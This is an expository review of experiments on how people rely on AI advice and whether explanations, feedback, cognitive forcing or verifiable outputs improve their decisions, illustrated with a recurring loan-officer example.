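*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal user who has the same information. The ideal user sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks the likelier one. The benchmark is this user's expected score. The baseline is the expected score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. The gap between the two scores is the most a person could gain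 by judging case by case.

The officer's floor is 80, the score she would get by always following the model. If the applications contain enough clues for an ideal user to tell whether she or the model is right in every disagreement, the benchmark is 94, because even that user would miss the 6 cases where both are wrong. Her original score of 81 is only 1 point above the floor, out of a possible 14.

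Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall in two. They imagine an ideal user who has to switch exactly as often as the real person did but can choose the best cases for it. The distance from the benchmark down to this restricted user is *reliance loss*, the cost of following the AI too much or too little. The distance from there down to the real person is *discrimination loss*, the cost of following it in the wrong cases. (They state both as fractions of the gap between floor and benchmark. The table keeps them in cases out of 100.)

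| | No explanation | Explanation that raises deference | Explanation that helps her discriminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score with that many switches | 93 | 85 | 93 |
| Actual score | 81 | 81 | 89 |
| Reliance loss | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 4 | 4 |

She scores 81 both without an explanation and with the one that raises deference, but the two scores need different remedies. Without an explanation, she switches to the model's answer about as often as she should, so telling her to trust it more, or to trust it less, would barely improve her score. With the explanation, she mostly needs to switch less often.

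However, this split can make someone seem better at telling cases apart when they are only deferring more. Her discrimination loss falls from 12 to 4 when her deference rises, even though her odds of switching show no improvement in discrimination. Someone who always switched would have no discrimination loss, because they would not be choosing when to switch.

The benchmark of 94 is also generous. If nothing in the applications distinguished the 24 cases from the 14, an ideal user would follow the model every time and get 80. Researchers rarely know how much useful information a case contains, especially when it is a page of text. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, they assume every outcome in the data was foreseeable. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and use only patterns that also hold in separate data kept for checking.

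They applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it gave better results than almost anything people did with its help. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Telling people the AI's accuracy produced a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of important words, which fits the idea that people need to know how well an AI performs as well as how it works.

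Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where it changed the diagnosis. On questions from the US law school admission test, people with AI advice had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Adding explanations had brought no further gain, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirm that people followed the AI more often than the ideal user would, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Riedl and Weidmann found that, across the experiment's three tasks, people achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. They also found that the advantage over the AI alone on the law questions may not carry over to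 other questions of the same kind.

In the remaining experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it from the start. Schemmer's rates and this framework both depend on a first answer, but asking for one can change the behaviour they are meant to measure.

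The framework applies only when someone chooses between two answers, so it doesn't fit an officer who estimates a sum of money and settles on a figure between her own and the model's. It also doesn't show whether people follow the AI on the wrong cases because they misjudge the AI or because they misjudge themselves.

### What participants could have known

Comparing people with an ideal user is only fair if the experiment gave them the information the ideal user has. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that most experiments on AI advice don't do this. Of the 46 studies they examined, 39 set tasks with a right answer that participants could not be sure of, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as over-reliance. Only 7 of the 39 gave participants in every condition enough information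 to work out the best decision. Another 3 did so in some conditions, 25 did not give enough, and 4 reported too little to judge.

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented study. Participants decide whether to book flights, with the help of an AI that predicts delays. The researchers tell them that the AI is 80% accurate and show its confidence in each prediction, but never say how common delays are or exactly what the confidence figure means. Participants who also get explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

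People can't judge whether to believe an AI's warning from its accuracy alone. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 10 flights in 100 are late, it flags 8 of those and 18 of the punctual ones, so only 8 of its 26 warnings are right. If 50 in 100 are late, 40 of its 50 warnings are right. A sensible person would ignore the warning in the first case and heed it in the second, but these participants don't know how common delays are, so they have to guess, and the researchers then count the guess as bias.

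Schemmer's hotel experiment has a similar weakness. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on half of them, and they gave participants no accuracy figures. They call the 29.6% rate of correct switching severe under-reliance. Yet participants in that group were right 55.5% of the time on their own. When they disagreed with the AI, they were therefore right slightly more often than it was, so someone who knew only these averages would have done best never to switch.

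Hullman and colleagues argue that if participants aren't given base rates and scoring rules, and have to draw on what they know about flights or hotels, the experiment also tests whether their background beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. They say this applies even if, as researchers might object, real officers don't get that information either. They suggest collecting people's own predictions first and counting these as part of the available information, as Guo and colleagues do. They also want researchers to pay participants by the same rule they use to judge them, which only 7 of the 39 studies clearly did, and to report the best possible score.

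Their criticism does not invalidate every finding. A properly randomised experiment can still show that people made more correct decisions with an explanation than without one, but not that the people who did worse were reasoning badly.

### Evidence counted twice

A loan officer may also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice when she and the model use the same facts. Suppose she weighs an application in points, where positive points favour lending. Two late payments count for −3 and a reassuring interview for +4, which makes +1, so she would lend. The model's answer is based only on the late payments and amounts to −3. If she adds that to her own total, she gets −2 and refuses, although she had already counted the late payments and the model's answer added no new information.

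Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. The person and the AI each hold some pieces of evidence, and the *overlap* is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person multiplies the AI's total by a trust weight, where 1 is full trust, and adds the result to her own total. An ideal user who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than the person or the AI alone. If the user ignores the overlap, the best performer may be the combination, the person alone or the AI alone.

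AI advice can make a person less accurate when the AI has less evidence than she does and mostly repeats what she knows. If she trusts the AI fully, this can happen once the overlap in their evidence passes one half. At an overlap of 90%, the advice makes her less accurate unless the AI has at least 80% as much evidence as she does. If they have equal amounts, double counting the shared evidence makes her overconfident but doesn't change her yes-or-no answers, because an ideal user would shrink both totals by the same factor. Lower trust limits the damage from a redundant AI but wastes more of a strong one's advice, so full trust is not always best.

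Kong and colleagues fitted this to ChatBench, a set of experiments in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone and then with one of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI. The estimated trust weight was 0.285, so people gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. The overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama.

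These estimates give little support to the idea that double counting is the main problem. The trust weight is so low that ignoring overlap completely would harm a person only if the overlap exceeded about 86%. The data also rule out complete neglect of overlap, though they can't show how well people allow for it. The evidence that the workers trusted GPT-4o too little is clearer. They followed it in 70% of disagreements. In a simulation, a rule that followed it in 92% raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%.

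Hullman's objection applies even to the conclusion about trust. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right in up to 50 attempts. The workers saw only their own exchange with the AI, so some of what looks like distrust may be a lack of information. For Llama, the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only the workers' confidence and the AI's accuracy.

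Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same data about whether people working with an AI do better than the AI alone. Using the ChatBench dataset, Kong and colleagues find that GPT-4o was more accurate alone (88.4%) than people working with it (85.1%). Riedl and Weidmann use the same dataset but put GPT-4o's accuracy alone at 71%, and find that people working with it did better. Much of the difference is probably because Kong and colleagues kept only the cases in which the AI gave a definite answer, which excluded those where a person had the most to add.

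## What explanations add to AI advice in experiments

When people can already see an AI's answer, adding an explanation improves their decisions very little on average. Studies that seem to show a bigger benefit often compare people who get both the answer and an explanation with people who get no help at all. Suppose a loan officer judges 70 of 100 applications correctly alone, and 81 when she sees the model's answers and the reasons for them. The reasons may have contributed nothing to the improvement, and to find out whether they did, the bank would need another group of officers who see only the answers.

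### Showing people the whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a linear formula, like the bank's. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, but only some saw the formula with its weights. This explanation was completely faithful because it was the model itself. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the formula used all eight facts or just the number of bathrooms and the floor area.

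In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten New York apartments, learning the real price each time, and then priced twelve more. People who saw the short formula were the best at predicting the model's output. They also expressed slightly more confidence in the model than people who got predictions from the long formula without seeing it. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, even though people would have priced ordinary apartments more accurately on average by copying the model.

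The last apartment was an unusual one that the researchers had made up, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so the two surplus bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000, nearly as much as the whole floor area of 726 square feet did. People who saw the formula could have noticed this and marked the price down, but they corrected it less than people who didn't see the formula. The researchers had used the weights to work out which apartments the model would misprice, but the participants were trying to price an apartment rather than find a fault in the model.

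The same thing happened with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average. It did not happen in a third experiment, in which people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the formula corrected the price less than those who didn't, as before. People who got the warning corrected the price more, whether or not they saw the formula, which made no clear difference in this group.

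These experiments show that people can understand a model better without making better decisions with it. They tested only one kind of model and a few unusual apartments, so they don't show that transparency usually does harm.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out a weakness in earlier studies that reported a benefit from explanations. The AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people, who could therefore improve just by deferring to it more. In one of the studies, people judged 51% of hotel reviews correctly on their own, the AI judged 87% correctly, and people with the AI's help reached 75%.

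Bansal and his co-authors ran an experiment with an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions, and people in pilot tests had done about as well. Participants learned the right answer after every item. Those judging reviews could earn a bonus, but not by simply copying the AI. Both Guo and colleagues and Riedl and Weidmann later reanalysed the data.

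The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its percentage confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words that supported either the AI's answer alone or both possible answers. For law questions, it was short written arguments, which a researcher prepared because no automatic method of the time could produce reasonable ones.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words supporting that answer. The margin of error on the difference between the last two scores is about 1.5 points, so the highlights are unlikely to have added more than a point. The other tasks gave the same result. People with AI help beat both the AI alone and unaided people in every condition, but explanations did not increase their lead.

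The totals combine two opposite effects on the beer reviews and law questions. An explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This happens when people defer more without getting better at telling good advice from bad. On the book reviews, however, the explanation helped by about 5 points even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task.

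They also tried explaining both answers only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, as intended, but their final answers were no better. A person who has good reason to doubt the AI may still not know the right answer.

Explanations had little room to improve on the confidence score, because people could use the score alone to see where to be careful. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, and seven were among the 25 reviews it was least confident about.

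When a researcher hand-picked the highlights used as explanations and adjusted them to the AI's confidence, 70% of participants said the AI's assistance had helped them judge beer reviews, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The two groups' accuracy was not measurably different.

### Pooling the experiments

Experiments on apartments, beer and law questions use different scores, so researchers who pool them convert the results to a common unit. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In the beer task, the standard deviation was about 5 or 6 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be about half a percentage point, or a quarter of one review out of 50.

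Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations didn't reduce this shortfall, which was 0.25 in results with explanations and 0.21 in results without, a difference that could easily be chance.

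Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. For example, Cabrera and colleagues tested people with an AI that was 73% accurate. People who classified birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People who looked for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better if they had copied the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. AI has become much more accurate since these experiments, so it now outperforms people on more tasks.

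However, this analysis is a weak test of explanations because the experiments with and without them also differed in their tasks, models and participants. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, avoids much of this problem by comparing groups within the same experiment. He pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks where each decision was right or wrong. The intervals in the table show the range of average effects that fit the data.

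| Effect of AI advice with an explanation | Gain in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Compared with AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| … in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| … in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| … with feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| … with example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
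| … with counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the 0.52 must come from the AI's answers, since explanations add only about 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had seen explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person who had seen only the AI's answers about 52 or 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if explanations did nothing.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for instance, whether it described how participants were assigned to groups and whether any were excluded afterwards. Gains tended to be larger in studies at higher risk. In the low-risk studies, the gain was 0.05 and may well be zero. The interval for those studies ends at 0.14, so even an average benefit that is small by the usual convention is unlikely.

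Feature attributions are the only kind of explanation in the table with a gain clearly above zero. This doesn't show that they are the best kind, because the intervals for the other two are wide and both include 0.11. Haag found no reliable difference between the three.

An effect this small also helps explain why single studies contradict each other. An experiment would need nearly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.09. Bansal and colleagues had about 100 in each, which is better suited to detecting effects of about 0.4. Most experiments of that size will miss a gain as small as 0.09, and the few that detect it will tend to overestimate it.

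An average can hide real differences between settings, which researchers call *heterogeneity*. They commonly report the share of the variation between results that sampling chance can't explain. This share was 97.7% for Vaccaro's comparison with the better of the two alone, and 50% for Haag's comparison with AI advice alone, but neither percentage shows how large the differences are. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier and smaller analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), found an average gain over AI advice alone of 0.07. It estimated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so an explanation could help a lot in one setting and do serious harm in another.

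Haag's larger collection looks more uniform. When he removed five unusual results, the share of unexplained variation fell from 50% to 15%, and the average gain hardly changed. Removing outliers is bound to make the remaining results look more alike. Still, the analysis suggests that explanations add little in all but a few of the settings researchers have tried.

### Learning the right answer

The gains may have been small because participants rarely got a chance to learn how to use the explanations. Users of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, for instance, could learn to distrust highlighted punctuation only if they found out when the system had been wrong.

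In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by re-examining the 74 papers in Vaccaro's analysis. Only ten included any participants who got *outcome feedback*, meaning that they learned the right answer during the main task. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases with no practice.

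Berger and colleagues compared people who had AI help with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, they did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

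The idea is plausible, but these figures don't measure what explanations add. They compare a person who has AI help with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, and the person with help can do better for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In Bansal's experiment, one of the ten with feedback, participants who saw explanations beat both the AI and unaided people. That result counts in favour of combining explanations with feedback, even though participants did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

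Berger's analysis also has little evidence on explanations combined with feedback. It includes only 24 results with both, compared with 148 with explanations but no feedback. According to the preprint's supplement, only four of the ten feedback studies showed people explanations.

Above all, the finding is correlational. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so those with feedback may have done better for some other reason. Bansal and colleagues, for example, gave feedback but also chose an AI about as accurate as its users and paid people for accuracy. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis twelve times, each time controlling for one of the other factors that Vaccaro had recorded, and the direction of the result never changed. But these checks adjusted for only one difference at a time and couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones.

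They also examined three datasets that recorded each decision in order. Over time, people followed a better-performing AI more closely when the task gave them informative signals to learn from. This shows that people can learn when to rely on an AI, but it doesn't show that explanations help them learn this.

An experiment could settle the question by assigning people at random to four groups, all with the same task and the same AI:

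| | No feedback | Right answer after each case |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | Group A | Group B |
| AI's answer and explanation | Group C | Group D |

After a training period, all participants would judge new cases without feedback, so that any remaining difference came from what they had learned. The gain from explanations is C minus A for the groups trained without feedback and D minus B for those trained with it. If Berger and colleagues are right, D minus B will be clearly larger. With about 350 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two gains. It would be worth repeating the experiment with a more accurate and a less accurate AI, because the AI's accuracy mattered so much in Vaccaro's analysis.

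### How unlike real decisions the tasks are

Even if feedback makes explanations useful, many people who work with AI get very little of it. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and if the bank turns Ana down, it will never learn whether she would have repaid. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from feedback that is late or unreliable.

Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent research on reliance in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* and argued that it largely fails to reproduce realistic decisions. According to Berger's supplement, all 370 results in Vaccaro's analysis came from laboratory or online experiments, 332 came from single-session studies, and only 141 came from studies that reported rewarding people for good performance. In Bansal's experiment, people spent about 17 seconds on each review.

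It isn't clear whether explanations would help more or less in real work than in experiments. A professional often knows things the model doesn't, such as that Ana's late payments were the bank's own error, whereas someone rating a stranger's beer review seldom does. A loan officer may also use the same model for months and learn its weaknesses. But she has a queue of applications and may stop reading the explanations after the first week, which a half-hour experiment wouldn't reveal.

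A bank might also care about more than accuracy. Haag notes that his analysis leaves out decision time, mental effort and longer-term learning. An explanation that let officers reach equally good decisions in half the time would be useful, but it would appear in his table as having no effect.

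## When people check an explanation and when they defer to it

An explanation can help someone catch an AI's mistake only if they use it to check the answer. They have to notice that something might be wrong, decide that checking is worth the effort, compare the explanation with the case, and be willing to override the AI.

Suppose again that the late payments on Ana's record are a clerical error by the bank. The attribution table shows the loan officer that they lowered Ana's score by 30 points. The officer may never read that row because she has already made up her mind from the score beside it. She may read it but not check it, because she has forty more applications to get through and the model is usually right. If she stops to think, she may decide that late payments are a sensible reason to refuse a loan, without opening Ana's account to see whether they happened. And if she finds the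 error, she may still let the refusal stand because she can't be sure that Ana will repay.

The odd apartment in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments shows how easily people miss a problem. Bansal's participants sometimes doubted the AI but didn't find the right answer. The dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) suggests that analogies and conversational explanations can give people an illusion of understanding, which makes them rely too much on the AI.

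*Automation bias* is the tendency to go along with an automatic system instead of checking for oneself. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, describe two kinds of error it causes: commission errors, when people follow a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Explanations are better suited to preventing commission errors, because a system that raises no alarm usually gives the user nothing to check.

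### The price of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is often a choice, rather than the flaw in thinking that the word "bias" suggests. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to lose by not checking, though not necessarily consciously.

In its simplest form, a check that always finds the error is worth making if

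effort of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × loss from an unnoticed error.

In one of the group's experiments, people earned a bonus of 50 cents for some mazes they solved correctly and 1 cent for others. Suppose the AI is wrong about one maze in five, and a participant values their time at 20 cents a minute, roughly what these studies paid. When the bonus is 50 cents, accepting the AI's answer unchecked costs the participant 10 cents on average, so checking is worthwhile if it takes less than 30 seconds. When the bonus is 1 cent, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than about half a second.

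An explanation changes what people do only if it brings the effort below that limit. With made-up checking times and a limit of 30 seconds, it would work like this:

| Maze and explanation | Time to check the answer | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, no explanation | 10 seconds | Yes |
| Easy, route drawn on the maze | 5 seconds | Yes |
| Hard, no explanation | 120 seconds | No |
| Hard, route drawn on the maze | 20 seconds | Yes |
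| Hard, route written out in words | 100 seconds | No |

Vasconcelos and her co-authors tested this account in five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated AI named an exit and was right about 80% of the time. It explained its answer by showing a route to that exit, and when the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, drawing the route on the maze reduced over-reliance in hard mazes (50 squares by 50), and people also got more answers right. It made no measurable difference to over-reliance in easy mazes (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25), though the researchers had expected a reduction in the medium ones too. At every maze size, routes written out as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted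 a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version. People also over-relied less when the bonus was higher.

The last experiment measured how much people valued explanations. People could earn 100 credits for solving a maze without an explanation or fewer credits for solving it with one, and the offer changed with each choice. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

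The account fits these results well, but it is easy to apply too broadly. The group suggests that Bansal's explanations didn't reduce over-reliance because the reviews were too easy to need an explanation and the arguments about the law questions were too hard to follow. Both may be true, but unless researchers measure effort beforehand, they can attribute almost any failure to a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard.

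The inequality also implies that if the AI is wrong about one maze in a hundred, a check is worth only a second and a half of a person's time, even with the 50-cent bonus. People therefore have good reason to check an accurate system less, which makes its remaining mistakes more likely to get through. The person checking may also not be the one who bears the loss, as when the bank wrongly refuses Ana and the officer loses nothing.

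### Answers that are easier to verify than to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. Computer scientists know many problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. In a large maze, for example, finding a route means trying many dead ends, but checking a proposed route only means following it.

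To support their claim, Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five tasks, and in all five, people with AI help did better than either the person or the AI alone. People with AI help didn't do better than both in 21 of the other 24 tasks. They did in the remaining three, but they also did when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results had been published, so the results could have influenced their judgments.

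The same type of explanation can let a reader verify an AI's answer on one task but not on another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader doesn't need to check anything else. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible. In a maze, a valid route confirms the exit the AI chose, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't rule that exit out, because another route may lead to it.

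Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability when someone has a single decision to make. If an AI guessed the exit of a maze and a separate program then drew a valid route to it, the route would be an unfaithful explanation of the guess, but it would still prove the answer right.

Feature weights, by contrast, don't let a person check whether a forecast is right. Ana's table may show exactly how the formula reached 410, and the officer can check every multiplication, but she still can't tell whether Ana would repay. That depends on things the officer doesn't know and the model has no data on, such as whether Ana will keep her job. The forecast may therefore be right or wrong whether or not the weights look sensible.

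The officer can, however, verify the inputs, for example by opening the account to see whether Ana paid late. This is useful, but it only catches errors in the data.

### Inspectors and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested explanations on people doing the work they are trained for. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each image, with scores below 90 indicating a possible problem. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking the suspicious area.

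The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on normal images and the accuracy on images with a problem. This stops people from scoring well just by passing every image.

| | Boards, score only | Boards, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
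| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

These gains are roughly one standard deviation for the factory workers and half of one for the radiologists, compared with Haag's pooled average of 0.09. They also required no extra time.

With the heatmap, the factory workers followed the AI more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. On average they did slightly better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. They could also compare the marked spot with the same spot in a picture of a faultless board to see whether a component was missing, which takes little expertise. When Senoner and his co-authors repeated the task with untrained people online, the heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as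 much as the workers' 7.7.

The radiologists' results look more like deference. They followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because the AI was more accurate (82.2%) than radiologists who saw only its score, deferring to it more was enough to raise their average accuracy. They raised fewer false alarms but found no more lesions. A mark on an X-ray shows a radiologist where to look, but she still has to judge whether the shadow there is a lesion.

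Both experiments provide little evidence on overruling the AI. Judging by its accuracy figures, the AI made only five mistakes in each set of images, so a different five could have given a different result. Defects and lesions were also more common than in ordinary work, and people who rarely see one may check less carefully.

### Making people answer first or wait

If an explanation doesn't make checking easy enough, a designer can make deferring harder. *Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before accepting its answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and her colleagues tested three versions of this with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation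 immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion.

The three versions had similar results, so the table combines them:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

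Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI but didn't come close to eliminating it. When the AI was wrong, people who had never seen its suggestion did much better than those who had.

Forcing also hardly changed accuracy over all the meals. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. The figures imply that they chose the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals, down from 72%. A bank would benefit from this trade-off only if following a bad recommendation cost more than rejecting a good one.

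People found the forcing versions more complex, and they tended to do worse on a system's mistakes if they said they would like to use it often. Designers who follow users' preferences may therefore drop the version that protects them best. Delays also slow the work, since a loan officer who waits 30 seconds on each application would spend 50 minutes waiting for every hundred.

### Explanations aimed at the likely mistake

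A gentler remedy is for the AI to guess what the person would have answered and explain why its own answer is better. This applies Miller's idea that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with 628 people, who chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters.

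The researchers first collected other people's unaided choices and trained a model to predict the most likely wrong answer. For example, if the AI recommended running for weight loss and most people would have picked Pilates, the explanation compared the two and noted that only running is cardio. An ordinary explanation listed the reasons for running without mentioning Pilates. Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with one kind of help or none, then five more alone. The table shows how well they did on the last five, adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

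| Help during the middle 14 tasks | Later accuracy without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| AI's answer compared with a random alternative | 41% |
| AI's answer compared with the person's own first answer | 43% |
| AI's answer compared with the likely wrong answer | 47% |

People learned more from the comparison with the likely wrong answer than from the ordinary explanation, and they were about as accurate with either while they had the AI's help. The comparison worked at least as well as making people answer first, and people felt more competent and more in control. But the gain of eight percentage points is less than half a question out of five, and nobody tested whether it lasted beyond the session.

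This approach requires data on the mistakes people make, which many organisations don't have. It also depends on the AI being right. When the simulated AI was wrong, the researchers had it recommend the popular wrong answer, so the explanation supported the misconception it was supposed to correct.

### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller argues that a system should help people test their own ideas by showing them evidence for and against each option, instead of recommending one. He calls this approach *evaluative AI*. He still sees a place for recommendations, for example when an organisation has to make decisions at scale.

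Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. Given six facts about a house, people estimated how likely it was to sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer. A third saw the evidence on all three prices, also without the answer.

The evidence consisted of numerical weights. Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace, compared with 20% of the rest. A fireplace is three times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 in favour of a high price. Having no fireplace is half as common among high-priced houses (40% against 80%), which gives a weight of about −0.7. If the features are independent, the weights for a house can be added.

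People who saw the evidence on every price judged more accurately and over-relied on the AI less than people who saw its answer. They rejected good advice slightly more often than that group, but less often than people who saw evidence on one hidden answer.

Fok and Weld give a reason to expect this. A route to one of three exits does little to show which exit is nearest, but routes to all three let a person compare them. Comparing takes more reading. With three prices and six facts, a person has 18 weights to read, and a doctor choosing between twenty diagnoses would have far more. The recommendation was also not very well hidden, because anyone who added up the weights could find it. The three prices were equally common in the data, so the price with the highest total was the model's own answer.

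### Warnings about the AI's weaknesses

Telling people where an AI is weak should help them decide when to check it. Suppose the bank's model is wrong about 20 of every 100 applicants. If the bank tells the officer only this, she has no reason to check one application more carefully than another. But suppose the bank also tells her that the model is wrong about half of the 25 applicants who are self-employed and a tenth of the 75 who aren't. She can then concentrate on those 25 applications, which contain 12 or 13 of the 20 mistakes.

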